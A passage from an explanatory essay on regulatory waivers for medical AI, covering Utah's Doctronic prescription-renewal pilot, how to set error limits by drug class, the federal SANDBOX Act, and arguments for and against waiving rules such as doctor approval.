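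The limit of 1 in 100 is only an example. The state could choose a better one by asking the same independent doctors to judge a sample of renewals from ordinary clinics. If doctors at those clinics approved 2 unsafe renewals in 100, a limit of 1 in 100 might keep a useful service from patients.

An average over all drugs could also hide a dangerous group. If the 1,000 renewals included 20 for blood thinners and four of those were unsafe, the software would pass the overall test despite getting a fifth of its blood-thinner renewals wrong. The riskiest drugs therefore need separate claims. For example, doctors could keep approving blood-thinner renewals until they had reviewed 300 without finding an unsafe one. This is a good argument for the review by drug class described in the news reports.

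### Waiving federal rules

Utah can promise not to enforce its own rules, but it can't make that promise for federal rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends partly on the FDA, which could still decide to intervene.

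The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or changed for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. Companies would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. The agency responsible for each rule would assess the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

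Supporters of waivers argue that old rules can block products that lawmakers never imagined. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, says applicants often contend that the legislature wouldn't have wanted to stop them. If a law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, nobody can learn from real use how safe renewals are without a doctor's approval. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports sandboxes, adds that an agreement can settle in advance who is responsible. A pharmacist who accepted an AI renewal outside the pilot might break professional rules.

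Critics reply that the waived rule may be what keeps people safe. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarises, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company greatly changes a product after approval without the same scrutiny. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer a common licensing standard for medical AI, like the one for doctors. Utah is considering a similar idea, a "digital residency" in which the state would monitor the software.

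The Utah case gives both sides some support. A waiver is necessary to learn what happens when no doctor approves the renewals, and the state used its supervision to improve the contract. But the evidence from the first five months came from renewals that doctors had approved, so the state could probably have collected most of it without waiving the requirement for a licensed prescriber. The state also left the Medical Licensing Board out until the pilot was running. The SANDBOX Act's power to overrule agencies could lead to the same mistake nationally.

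A waiver law could require a company to test its product with the rule still in force before receiving each waiver. The responsible agency would have to accept, before the test, both the claim being tested and the observation that would refute it. The waiver would begin only if the test did not refute the claim, cover only the version that passed, and end automatically if later results refuted the claim. Some products can't be tested while the rule applies, and for those the agency could allow a small trial with a fixed number of users. Ten years of waivers would be much easier to defend if they met these conditions than if they relied on a company's own description of its risks.
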